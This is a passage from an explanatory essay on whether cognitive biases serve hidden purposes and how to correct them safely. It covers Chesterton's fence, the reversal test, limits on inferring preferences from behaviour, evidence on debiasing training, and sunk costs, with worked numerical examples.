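These calculations answer two common complaints about the rule. One is that it ignores the drawbacks of keeping things. Chesterton's first reformer says only that he sees no use in the fence, but another of Armstrong's readers pointed out that people who want to remove something usually object to its effects. Taken literally, Chesterton's rule would make them put up with those effects until they found a use. The woman should weigh the upkeep instead. If the probability of a use is 0.17, the fence is worth keeping when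 upkeep is £1,000, but not when it rises above £1,667.

The other complaint is that the rule can require endless inquiry, because Chesterton sends anyone without an answer away to think again and sets no limit on how often. But more information is valuable only if it might change a decision. When the probability is 0.17, the woman plans to keep the fence, so an investigator could at best save her the upkeep of a useless one, and even a certain answer is worth at most £833 to her. When the probability is 0.05, she plans to remove the fence, and a certain answer is worth at most £429. She should stop looking when the next search would cost more than it could be worth.

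The complaint that the rule protects whatever happens to exist is harder to answer. Armstrong made this complaint by applying the rule to reform itself. He argued that democracies with market economies have an established practice of taking down fences, with a decent record, and that by Chesterton's own rule nobody should interfere with that practice unless they fully understand it. His examples include the founding of Britain's National Health Service, minimum standards for child workers and the extension of the vote. Opponents had warned that such reforms would destroy prosperity.

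One reader replied that nobody had worked to create this practice, so it was not a fence in Chesterton's sense. Another disagreed, arguing that Enlightenment thinkers designed democracy and free markets partly to make old institutions easier to dismantle. A better reply is that Armstrong's reformers had not acted blindly. Britain took nearly a century, from 1832 to 1928, to give women and men equal voting rights, and opponents of each step explained at length what the old restrictions were for. Reformers who listened to them had done roughly what Chesterton asked.

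Armstrong also admitted that useful fences tend to have more defenders, so those already removed were probably less useful than those still standing. The good record of past removals may therefore be weak evidence about the next one. It is even weaker evidence about biases, because opponents and journalists have reasons to notice when a law goes wrong, but perhaps nobody will notice when someone's judgement gets worse after she trains herself out of a habit.

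Chesterton's rule can also favour the newer arrangement. Jason Crawford, in *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, imagines a reformer who wants to rebuild a fence that somebody tore down. By the same logic, he should first find out why they tore it down. An investor who trained himself to stop worrying about daily share prices may now wonder whether the worry kept him safe. Before he tries to bring it back, he should recall how it affected him. A monthly reminder to check his savings may protect him just as well.

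But both versions of the rule favour leaving things as they are until someone knows more. If people already prefer the status quo too strongly, the rule could make that bias worse.

### The reversal test

There is good evidence that people have such a preference. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and only 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

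Their test applies to anything that can be higher or lower. If someone thinks that both increasing and decreasing it would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Usually only a few of the possible levels are better than their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If she can't give a reason, she may have status quo bias.

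Loss aversion is a convenient bias to try this on because it comes in degrees. Suppose a woman gives losses twice the weight of gains. She turns down an even chance of winning £160 or losing £100 because the loss counts as £200 to her, although the bet would gain her £30 on average. A friend offers to help her reduce the weight to 1.5, which would lead her to take the bet. She declines the help because she is afraid of becoming reckless.

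The friend then asks whether she wants to increase the weight to 2.5. At that weight, she would have to turn down even a gamble in which she could win £240 or lose £100, and she doesn't want that either. She therefore thinks 2 is better than both 1.5 and 2.5.

She could defend this by saying that evolution set the weight at 2 because losing food could once mean starvation. Bostrom and Ord would check this answer for the weaknesses covered by the evolutionary optimality challenge, such as a trade-off that has changed. If she has savings, losing £100 doesn't put her at risk of starving, so the answer fails. It would be more convincing if she needed the £100 for rent.

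She might also say that changing would take too much effort, as Americans might say about switching to metric units. This is a fair point, but she would make the effort once and benefit for years. Or she might say that the change is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertain results may be better than expected as well as worse, so risk favours the existing state only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. Over 100 independent bets like the first one, she would gain £3,000 on average and have only about a 1 percent chance of losing money.

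Another possible defence is that her loss aversion offsets a second bias. If she regularly overestimates her chances of winning, a weight of 2 on losses may keep her out of bets that are worse than she thinks. This would be a good defence, but she would need evidence that she overestimates her chances.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a medicine is about to raise the woman's weight on losses to 2.5, and she learns a technique that lowers it by 0.5, so it stays at 2. A year later she stops taking the medicine, so her weight will fall to 1.5 unless she does something to raise it. If she would let it fall, she seems to think that 1.5 is better than 2, and she has a reason to learn the technique even if she never takes the medicine.

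Bostrom and Ord think her answer already accounts for risk and the cost of changing. That isn't quite true of the effort of learning the technique, because she has already made that effort by the time she answers. The technique might be worth learning to avoid 2.5 but not to get from 2 to 1.5.

The reversal test doesn't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, since clothes and buildings suit people's present heights. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

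The reversal test doesn't conflict with Chesterton's rule, even though Chesterton makes the reformer explain himself and Bostrom and Ord make the defender do it, because the two address different questions. Chesterton asks whether a fence has any use, which is likely if somebody built it. Bostrom and Ord are testing whether something is at its best level, which is unlikely unless selection, learning or a person had some way of adjusting it. The woman's loss aversion could therefore have a real purpose and still be too strong.

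### Whether behaviour shows what people want

The woman has one more possible answer, which is that she simply hates losing. If a £100 loss upsets her as much as losing another £100 would, then turning down the bet is a good choice and there is no error to correct. It might seem that anyone who watched her for long enough could tell whether this is true. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching is not enough. (This is the same Stuart Armstrong, and the two were studying how a computer might learn what people want.)

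They divide a person into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those values into actions, and it includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy, *π*, which is what she does in every possible situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Suppose an observer knows a person's policy *π* completely, so he can predict everything she does. He still has to infer her planner *p* and reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*. So if the observer allows for every possible bias, whatever she does is consistent with her wanting anything at all.

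Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer, although most people would suggest it and call such a planner absurd. The table lists six explanations of why the woman turns down bets.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Money | Well, except that she gives losses double weight |
| Money, and to avoid the pain of losing it | Perfectly |
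| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| To have less money | By the first woman's method, but picking what it rates as worst for her |

All six explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The third, fourth and fifth need little more than a description of what she does. Any explanation that predicts her behaviour has to contain about that much information, so these three are among the simplest possible. The sixth reverses both parts of the first. This adds almost nothing to the program, so the observer can't use simplicity to tell a fairly sensible person who wants money from a perverse one who wants to be poor.

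The proof applies to programming languages in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they argue for this without proving it. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's biases has to include many odd details, such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim seems plausible, but even if it is wrong, the observer can't identify the right explanation by its simplicity, because the reversed explanation is just as simple.

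Their own example is Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to stay in. She may want the money and believe from her cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could see how she reached her decision could identify her motive, but only if he knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

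The theorem limits how well a search for a bias's purpose can work. Records of people's choices alone, however many, cannot show whether people are making a mistake or getting what they want.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Yet people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement must come from shared "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as sensible behaviour.

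*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) looks for assumptions that would let an observer work out what a person wants from what she does. It starts by assuming that she plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because she could be perverse in the same way every time. The observer can rule that out by also assuming that she usually does nearly what is best for her. Alternatively, he can learn her biases from tasks where he knows her goal, then use them to work out what she wants in other tasks.

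The loss-averse woman's friend could try this by asking her to play a game in which only the final number of points matters. If she still turns down good bets, her loss aversion is probably at least partly an error, although she may hate losing points too.

Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Learning the biases from data could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But this required a neural network that planned only approximately, and the harm from its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

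A wrong assumption can also make an observer confident in a wrong conclusion. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumes her only bias is to overvalue the present might conclude that she enjoys writing all night. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much behaviour reveals under the most common assumptions, and exactly how far a person can depart from each one before the conclusions go wrong. They think no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, but they cite experiments in which better models reduced the errors.

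The error management threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), is the chance of danger above which it is best to act, where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a miss. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) use this rule in reverse, to infer from people's choices how bad they consider one error relative to the other. If a doctor starts treating patients at a 10 percent chance of a heart attack, she must consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Her decisions about patients who obviously are or aren't having a heart attack reveal nothing about this, because any doctor would make the same ones. Under certain assumptions, the method works even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence, as long as she makes the best use of the rest.

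But the observer has to assume that she judges the probabilities correctly from the evidence she uses. If she thinks a patient with a 10 percent chance has a 30 percent chance, her choices mean that she considers a miss only about twice as bad as a false alarm. Her choices are the same either way, so the observer faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

A bias can even make a preference easier to see. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't show her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which one it is.

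Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a woman trying the restaurants in a new town. An observer who assumes only that her choices become nearly as good as possible on average can learn which restaurant is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. He can learn more if he assumes that she keeps choosing partly at random, with probabilities that eventually follow a fixed formula. For example, suppose the formula makes her chance of choosing a restaurant proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If she ends up going to one restaurant 73 percent of the time and another 27 percent, the first is worth about 1 unit more to her.

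The other paper, *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), models each choice as the joint product of two mental systems. If that assumption holds, an economist can infer a person's deliberate ranking from her choices among two and three options. The option she chooses least often may not be the one she ranks lowest, so how often she chooses an option is a poor guide to how good it is for her.

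*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that a person's behaviour doesn't fully reveal her beliefs about how the world works either, which makes it harder to predict what she will do in a new situation.

Each of these methods depends on an assumption that the observer can't justify from behaviour alone. When the observer can talk to the person, the easiest assumption to defend is that she knows something about what she wants. The friend can show the loss-averse woman what a year of refused bets would probably have paid, including the losses along the way, and ask whether she wishes she had taken them. If she does, her loss aversion looks like a mistake by her own standard. If she would still refuse, it looks more like a preference, and her friend should probably leave it alone.

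He shouldn't rely on asking her once. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite later research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values. He could ask her again a week later, and ask about the losses first.

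## Correct the bias reversibly and check the results

Suppose the loss-averse woman looks at a year of refused bets and wishes she had taken them. Her friend could show her the bets in batches of 100, so that she sees the likely total instead of each possible loss. He could give her a rule, such as taking any bet that is good on average and can't lose her more than £100. Or he could train her to mind losses less in general. Any of these might lead her to take the small bets, but the training could also change how she thinks about her rent, her job and her motorbike.

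### Narrow changes and broad ones

Changing how a decision is presented affects only that decision, and anyone can reverse the change. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from car buying. Over 100 miles, going from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves 1.25 gallons, while going from 34 to 50 saves only about 0.94, even though it looks like the bigger improvement. Buyers see this more easily when the label gives gallons per 100 miles. The new label doesn't change their habit of comparing numbers by subtraction, which works well for prices.

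A checklist or a second opinion can cover more decisions, and people can stop using it if it causes trouble. One useful checklist item is writing down why the first answer might be wrong. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that this reduces various biases. Someone who writes down her own answer before asking for a second opinion also has a record of which was better.

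Incentives are harder to undo than they seem. When some Israeli nurseries began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents did so, because the fine made lateness seem like something they could buy. Morewedge and colleagues warn that people may also lose motivation when an incentive stops.

Training is the broadest method because it is meant to improve even decisions the trainer never thought of. It is also the hardest to reverse because, as Korteling and colleagues point out, a brain can't simply erase what it has taken in. The effects may fade, but nobody can control when that happens.

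An example with invented numbers shows why this matters when a bias may have a purpose. Suppose the rule for small bets earns the woman £100 a month. The training would earn her £150 a month if her loss aversion has no other use, but would lose her £900 a month if her loss aversion has been keeping her out of ruinous ventures. Suppose also that her friend has searched for such a use without finding one, and that the chance that one exists is now 0.17.

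| Correction | Expected result over a year (£) |
| --- | --- |
| Rule for small bets | +1,200 |
| Training she can't undo | −342 |
| Training she can undo, if she notices any harm after two months | +1,188 |
| Training she can undo, if she notices any harm after six months | +576 |

Training she can't undo is better than the rule only if the chance that the bias has a hidden use is below about 5 percent. Being able to undo the training helps a great deal, but only if she notices the harm quickly.

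### What training achieves

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias. For a long time, researchers had little success debiasing people through training. Morewedge and colleagues tested two kinds of training in two experiments in Pittsburgh. They randomly assigned participants to play an educational detective game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both taught participants about three biases and how to avoid them, but only the game gave them practice and feedback on their mistakes.

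The first experiment covered three biases: confirmation bias, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. Of the 243 people who completed it in the laboratory, 196 took another test online eight weeks later. The second experiment covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think like oneself. It had 238 participants, of whom 192 took another test after 12 weeks. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

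| Training | Fall straight afterwards | Fall after 8 or 12 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at the tests. Korteling and colleagues describe another study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later, though the games had a larger effect. They also think the anchoring test was too unreliable to show anything. The comparison between the game and the training video is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Straight after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising the biases, but people who had played the game committed them less.

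Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after training, or had tested whether training changed real behaviour in a different setting. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified. Eleven of these tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases, which matter to intelligence analysts. Some effects lasted 12 weeks, but no study had followed people for longer, and Korteling and colleagues want studies of at least a year. They found too little evidence to conclude that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

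Only one of the 12 studies tested behaviour in a different setting. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered the first detective game to business students in Paris, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. In an ordinary class, where nobody mentioned the game, the students also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race or withdraw. The exercise was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

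Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't. The reduction is given as 29 percent in the abstract, but it is 19 percent, or 13 percentage points, when calculated from these figures. With this many students, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 25 points. The difference had not clearly faded among students who had played at least six weeks earlier.

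Students were not randomly assigned to play the game before or after the exercise, and those who played before it also scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for this, and also found one among students who played within a day or two before or after the exercise. The result is promising, but they did not preregister their plan, and the study needs to be replicated.

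### Whether anyone measured harm

Withdrawing was the right answer in the only case the students saw. If the game had just made them 13 points more likely to withdraw from anything risky, it would have looked equally successful, but they would have done 13 points worse on a case where they should have raced.

Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that didn't explain why fewer of them raced. Other details are less reassuring. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive fact. The game may have made them better at testing an idea, or only less keen on the tempting option. A second case with the opposite answer would help to show which.

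PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* treats the result as answering the worry that training makes people overcorrect or give up useful heuristics. The result does answer that worry for this one decision. But if confidence is as persuasive as the Munich experiment suggested, the students' lower confidence could harm any of them who have job interviews ahead.

The other experiments give no better evidence about harm. Morewedge and colleagues measured how biased people were and how much they knew about bias, and Korteling and colleagues report that the rest measured much the same outcomes. A more accurate belief can still leave someone worse off. For example, Morewedge and colleagues mention some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking, so correcting that belief might lead them to smoke more.

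### Declining to act on an argument

Most people who can't refute an argument for a strange conclusion carry on as before. Logically this is an error, because anyone who accepts the premises and the steps should accept the conclusion. Some members of the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, have tried to break the habit. They admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. In Yvain's essay *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a friend says that much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was to find or create people who believe a claim once someone has proved it to them.

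Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, suggests a possible purpose for the habit. People who grow up with a religion learn from others which commandments to ignore, while a convert may try to obey them all. Goetz thinks cultures develop illogical blind spots that let people live safely with dangerous ideas. Someone who learns to reason more consistently may lose the blind spot but keep the dangerous idea, correcting only one of two errors that offset each other.

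Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as missionaries' stories about new converts. One reader pointed out that people who choose a religion as adults are probably zealous to begin with. Goetz also cites a newspaper analysis in which over half of 75 terrorists had attended a Western college, but this may only show that people who plan attacks abroad have often lived abroad.

*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) puts his worry in logical form. A man holds a belief, convinces himself that it implies something else, and feels compelled to accept that too. But logic requires only that he be no surer of the original belief than of what it implies. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that hard work always brings success and 5 percent sure that his poor neighbour is lazy, and has treated the two beliefs as unrelated. When he notices that the first implies the second, his confidence in the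 first should fall to 31 percent and his confidence in the second should rise to 34 percent. He should revise both beliefs, but he still shouldn't conclude that his neighbour is lazy.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay as Yvain, makes a stronger case for the habit in a later version, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history and found it obviously right. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to them. Eventually he noticed that several cranks had persuaded him of theories that couldn't all be true. In fields where he can't tell good arguments from bad, he now ignores arguments like these and accepts what the professors think.

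This is sound reasoning about evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 unorthodox theories of ancient history is true, and a general reader finds 95 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones convincing. A theory that convinces him has only about a 1.1 percent chance of being true. If an archaeologist also finds 95 percent of the true theories convincing, but only 5 percent of the false ones, a theory that convinces her has about a 16 percent chance of being true. She should therefore look into the book if it convinces her, even though the general reader can ignore it.

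### What happened when people dropped the habit

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan describes what may be the results of dropping the habit. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with groups on its fringes. Perhaps half a dozen small groups had developed very strange beliefs. The best known, nicknamed the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths, and Brennan thinks its members acted on an obscure theory of decision-making under which they should always escalate when threatened. At Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, some researchers first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes and later came to believe in the occult.

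Most of the interviewees blamed the beliefs themselves, not just pressure from a leader or the group. But ten interviews, some of them with the author's friends and former partners, can't show that taking ideas seriously caused the trouble. The author made no comparison with other communities, and one interviewee doubted that such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. Many members were also poor, isolated or mentally ill when they joined.

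The most informative comparison is between teams at Leverage, because they shared an employer and much of a culture. Teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more normal than teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's minds. This suggests that acting on unusual arguments is less dangerous for people who regularly find out whether they were right, though the teams may have attracted different kinds of people.

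There are also good reasons to follow arguments anyway. One of Goetz's own examples is the American belief in equality. For generations, people held that belief with blind spots so large that it didn't move them to free slaves or let women vote, and those blind spots protected slaveholders. Alexander accepts that only people without the habit can discover that something basic is wrong. Brennan adds that rationalists were right early about COVID-19, when others were saying that masks didn't work.

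In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, Salamon (2010) thinks people can learn to follow arguments safely. She compares reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. Someone who knows the friend's weaknesses can listen to him and discount what he says accordingly. She recommends checking how well each way of reasoning has worked before, planning for the chance that a theory is wrong, and distrusting beliefs that change quickly. She also suggests paying attention to unease, such as the sinking feeling of a Communist touring Stalin's Russia. In a footnote, she mentions a colleague's objection that, according to studies, people can't discount a bad adviser properly, but she thinks tracking the adviser's record should at least help.

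Her examples of reasoning gone wrong include Ted Kaczynski (the Unabomber) and people who went to war for religion. One reader replied that such people put ideals above their own interests, which is different from reasoning too explicitly. If he is right, restoring the habit would not have stopped them.

The argument for the habit is strong in fields where a person can't tell good arguments from bad, but the evidence that dropping it does harm is weak. Someone who wants to drop it could start in a field she knows, where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. In other fields, she can think an argument through and still refuse to do anything drastic about it. If an argument has ten steps, each 90 percent likely to be right given the ones before, there is only a 35 percent chance that they are all right. Brennan suggests trusting long, abstract arguments less, especially if their conclusion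 is that it is all right to hurt people.

### What to record

People can easily feel that they have improved when they haven't. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Salamon, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, discusses how people who develop rationality techniques can avoid doing harm. She gives the example of a tutor who learns how to get students to signal that they understand, whether or not they do. Korteling and colleagues describe a study in which 58 percent of people who had one kind of training remembered deciding something differently because of it, but this doesn't show that they decided better.

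The records should therefore include results, with a separate count for each kind of mistake. Suppose a pharmacist queries too many prescriptions. Of the 1,000 she handles in a week, 10 contain a dangerous error. Her manager starts sending her a weekly count of her needless queries, and a colleague rechecks every prescription so the manager can see which errors she misses.

| Per week | Before | After |
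| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions queried | 60 | 30 |
| Dangerous errors caught | 9 | 7 |
| Needless queries | 51 | 23 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 1 | 3 |
| Total mistakes | 52 | 26 |

Her mistakes have halved, with 28 fewer needless queries but 2 more missed errors. If a missed error does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless query, which seems very likely, the note has made things worse. Someone who measured only accuracy would judge it a success.

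The manager knew to count missed errors because they are what her caution might prevent. Other purposes call for other checks.

| What the bias may do | Side effect to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid the worse of two mistakes | More of the worse mistake, even if there are fewer mistakes overall |
| Make up for scarce data, time or memory | Worse predictions on new cases, slower decisions or neglected work |
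| Offset another bias | Worse overall results, such as less work finished or less money saved |
| Influence other people | Colleagues, customers or rivals who behave differently |
| Protect against arguments one can't judge | Sudden large commitments, or a shrinking circle of friends |

If nobody has found a purpose for the bias, the best outcomes to watch are those the person ultimately cares about, such as her health, income or friendships.

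People often decide to correct a bias after an unusually bad spell, when things would probably have improved anyway. If the correction is easy to switch off, they can use it in alternate weeks and compare the results. This works for the pharmacist's note, but not for her training, because its effects carry over into the off weeks.

### When to reverse the correction

It is best to decide before the trial starts what would end it, while nobody has results to explain away. The pharmacist already missed about one error a week, so a single miss after the change is only weak evidence of harm. Suppose her manager stops sending the note after any week with three or more misses. If the note is harmless and misses occur independently, he will stop needlessly in about 8 percent of weeks. If it has raised the average to three a week, he has an 82 percent chance of stopping within two weeks. Stopping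 needlessly only brings back some extra queries, and he can start again, so a rule that stops too readily is better than one that waits too long. He should also stop if the needless queries haven't fallen after a month or so, because no benefit would then justify the risk.

Rare harms take much longer to show up. If a correction causes a disaster in 1 decision out of 200, someone would have to make about 600 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A person who makes ten such decisions a year can't wait that long, so she should also count near misses, or limit the correction to decisions where a disaster isn't possible.

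The loss-averse woman can immediately drop her rule for small bets. If she chose the training instead and is now tempted by ruinous ventures, she may not be able to get her old caution back. She could still make it a rule to wait a week and ask her friend before risking more than a month's rent.

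## The whole procedure applied to sunk costs

The loss-averse woman's rule of waiting a week can protect her before she puts money into a venture, but it doesn't tell her whether to put in more once the venture is going badly. Many people carry on because of what they have already spent, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. Textbooks treat it as a plain error, but several researchers have proposed a purpose for it, so it is a good bias for testing every step of the procedure.

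### Whether it is an error

Suppose she has spent £9,000 restoring a boat and needs another £3,000 to finish it. The boat is worthless unfinished and would sell for £2,500 finished. She will be £9,500 down if she finishes and £9,000 down if she stops. The £9,000 is gone either way, so it can't favour either choice, and she should stop. Ignoring the sunk cost can also lead her to continue. If the finished boat would sell for £4,000, she should finish it, because she would end up only £8,000 down.

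In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer tested whether people follow this rule. They asked 61 students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. In the scenario, both trips were on the same weekend and the students could return neither ticket. Thirty-three chose the more expensive Michigan trip.

When Arkes and Blumer described the choice as a prize, so that nobody had paid anything, 44 of 86 students still chose the more expensive trip. They may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better holiday, so the original result may not be as clear a case of honouring the larger sum as it looks. In a third group of 181 students, who answered the original question, only 61 chose the more expensive trip. Those who had studied economics did no better than the rest.

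Another question was about an airline building a plane that radar can't detect. A rival has just brought out a better one. When the airline had already spent $10 million and was 90 percent finished, 41 of 48 students would pay for the rest. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into such a plane. Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they raised the price to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But the first group could get a $10 million plane for roughly another $1 million, and no version offered that bargain to students whose airline had spent nothing.

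Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre gave random discounts to people who had already asked for a $15 season ticket. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the groups did not clearly differ. Arkes and Blumer split the season because they thought the effect might change over time. Over the whole season, the discounts made no statistically significant difference. Gwern's review, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, quotes the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues, who knew of no replication. Oddly, the $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one.

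*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports better evidence from a preregistered online experiment with 528 people. Most had to count letters in blocks of Latin words to earn a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a lottery with a 20 percent chance of $10. Of the 268 people who had earned the first lottery, 23 percent kept it, compared with 7 percent of the 197 people who had received it without working for it.

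The 7 percent already includes the effects of carelessness, suspicion of the offer and the endowment effect, so the other 16 points probably come from having worked for the lottery. The people who earned their lottery had to count well, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched, but good counters seem unlikely to be worse at comparing 10 with 20. Everyone knew the odds and could swap for free. For someone who wanted money, keeping the worse lottery was an error that lost her $1 on average.

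She may also have wanted to protect her sense of competence. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* suggests that this may be why people stick with their own work despite a lower chance of winning. If it was one of her reasons, she paid an average of $1 for the feeling, though we can't tell from her choice alone whether she would think that a fair price.

### Good reasons that look like the bias

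People often have reasons to continue that are unrelated to the money they have lost. Suppose the boatyard will charge the woman £800 to dispose of an unfinished hull. If the boat will sell for £2,500, she will lose another £500 by finishing it and £800 by stopping, so she should finish. The £800 is a future switching cost. She may also have promised her brother a sailing holiday, and care more about keeping her word than about £500.

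Past effort can also change the value of continuing. Ronayne and colleagues give the example of learning the violin. Someone who has practised for years probably enjoys playing more than a beginner does, so it makes sense for her to keep it up. They count a choice as a sunk cost effect only if the earlier effort leaves the value of the options unchanged.

One test, which Gwern quotes from an online comment, is to imagine having just been teleported into the present situation. A stranger who woke up as the boat's owner would still face the £800 charge and the disappointed brother. If the stranger would finish the boat, the owner can finish it too. If the stranger would stop, and the owner wants to continue only so that her £9,000 won't have been wasted, the owner is honouring a sunk cost. The test's weakness is that the stranger doesn't know why the owner started.

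### Price as a record of forgotten reasons

Nick Szabo defends considering sunk costs on the grounds that value is hard to measure, so people rely on signs of it, as a shopper judges an apple by its colour. The price someone paid is a sign of how much value she expected to get, and she may remember it after she has forgotten her reasons for paying it.

Szabo's example is a woman who bought a concert ticket months ago. On the night of the concert there is a blizzard, she has had an exhausting week, and she would rather stay home. The textbook advice is to do whatever she would now enjoy more. He replies that exhaustion may have made her a poor judge of that, and once the music starts she may remember why she wanted to come.

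Suppose she thought the concert was worth £60 when she bought the ticket, but tonight she thinks it is worth £20 and a quiet evening is worth £30. If the two estimates of the concert are equally reliable, she should average them, get £40, and go. If tonight's estimate deserves four times as much weight, perhaps because the singer has a cold, the average is £28 and she should stay in. If she has forgotten the £60 but remembers paying £50, she can still infer that she once thought the concert was worth at least that much.

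Szabo admits that honouring sunk costs is a mistake when an investment is plainly hopeless. His argument is also weak when people know more now than they did when they paid, as they usually do when a project has gone wrong. The boat's owner, for example, has learned a great deal about boatyards since she started.

This explanation also doesn't fit the cleanest experiments. The theatre-goers had decided to buy before they heard about any discount, so those who paid less hadn't expected less. In the lottery experiment, nobody needed to infer the odds. People might be carrying over a habit that works elsewhere, but the experiments provide no evidence of that. Anyone who writes down her reasons when she buys a ticket will have a better guide than its price.

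### Past spending as evidence about the future

McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom Gwern quotes at length, propose a different use for the same information. When nobody knows in advance how much work a project will take, each failed attempt is evidence about the chance that the next one will succeed.

Suppose a man is looking for a ring that is certainly in one of ten rooms, each equally likely. His neighbour is trying to mend an old radio. Half of such radios are beyond repair, and each evening's work on the others has a 30 percent chance of success.

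| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the ring is in the next room | Chance of mending the radio the next evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 6 | 25% | 3% |

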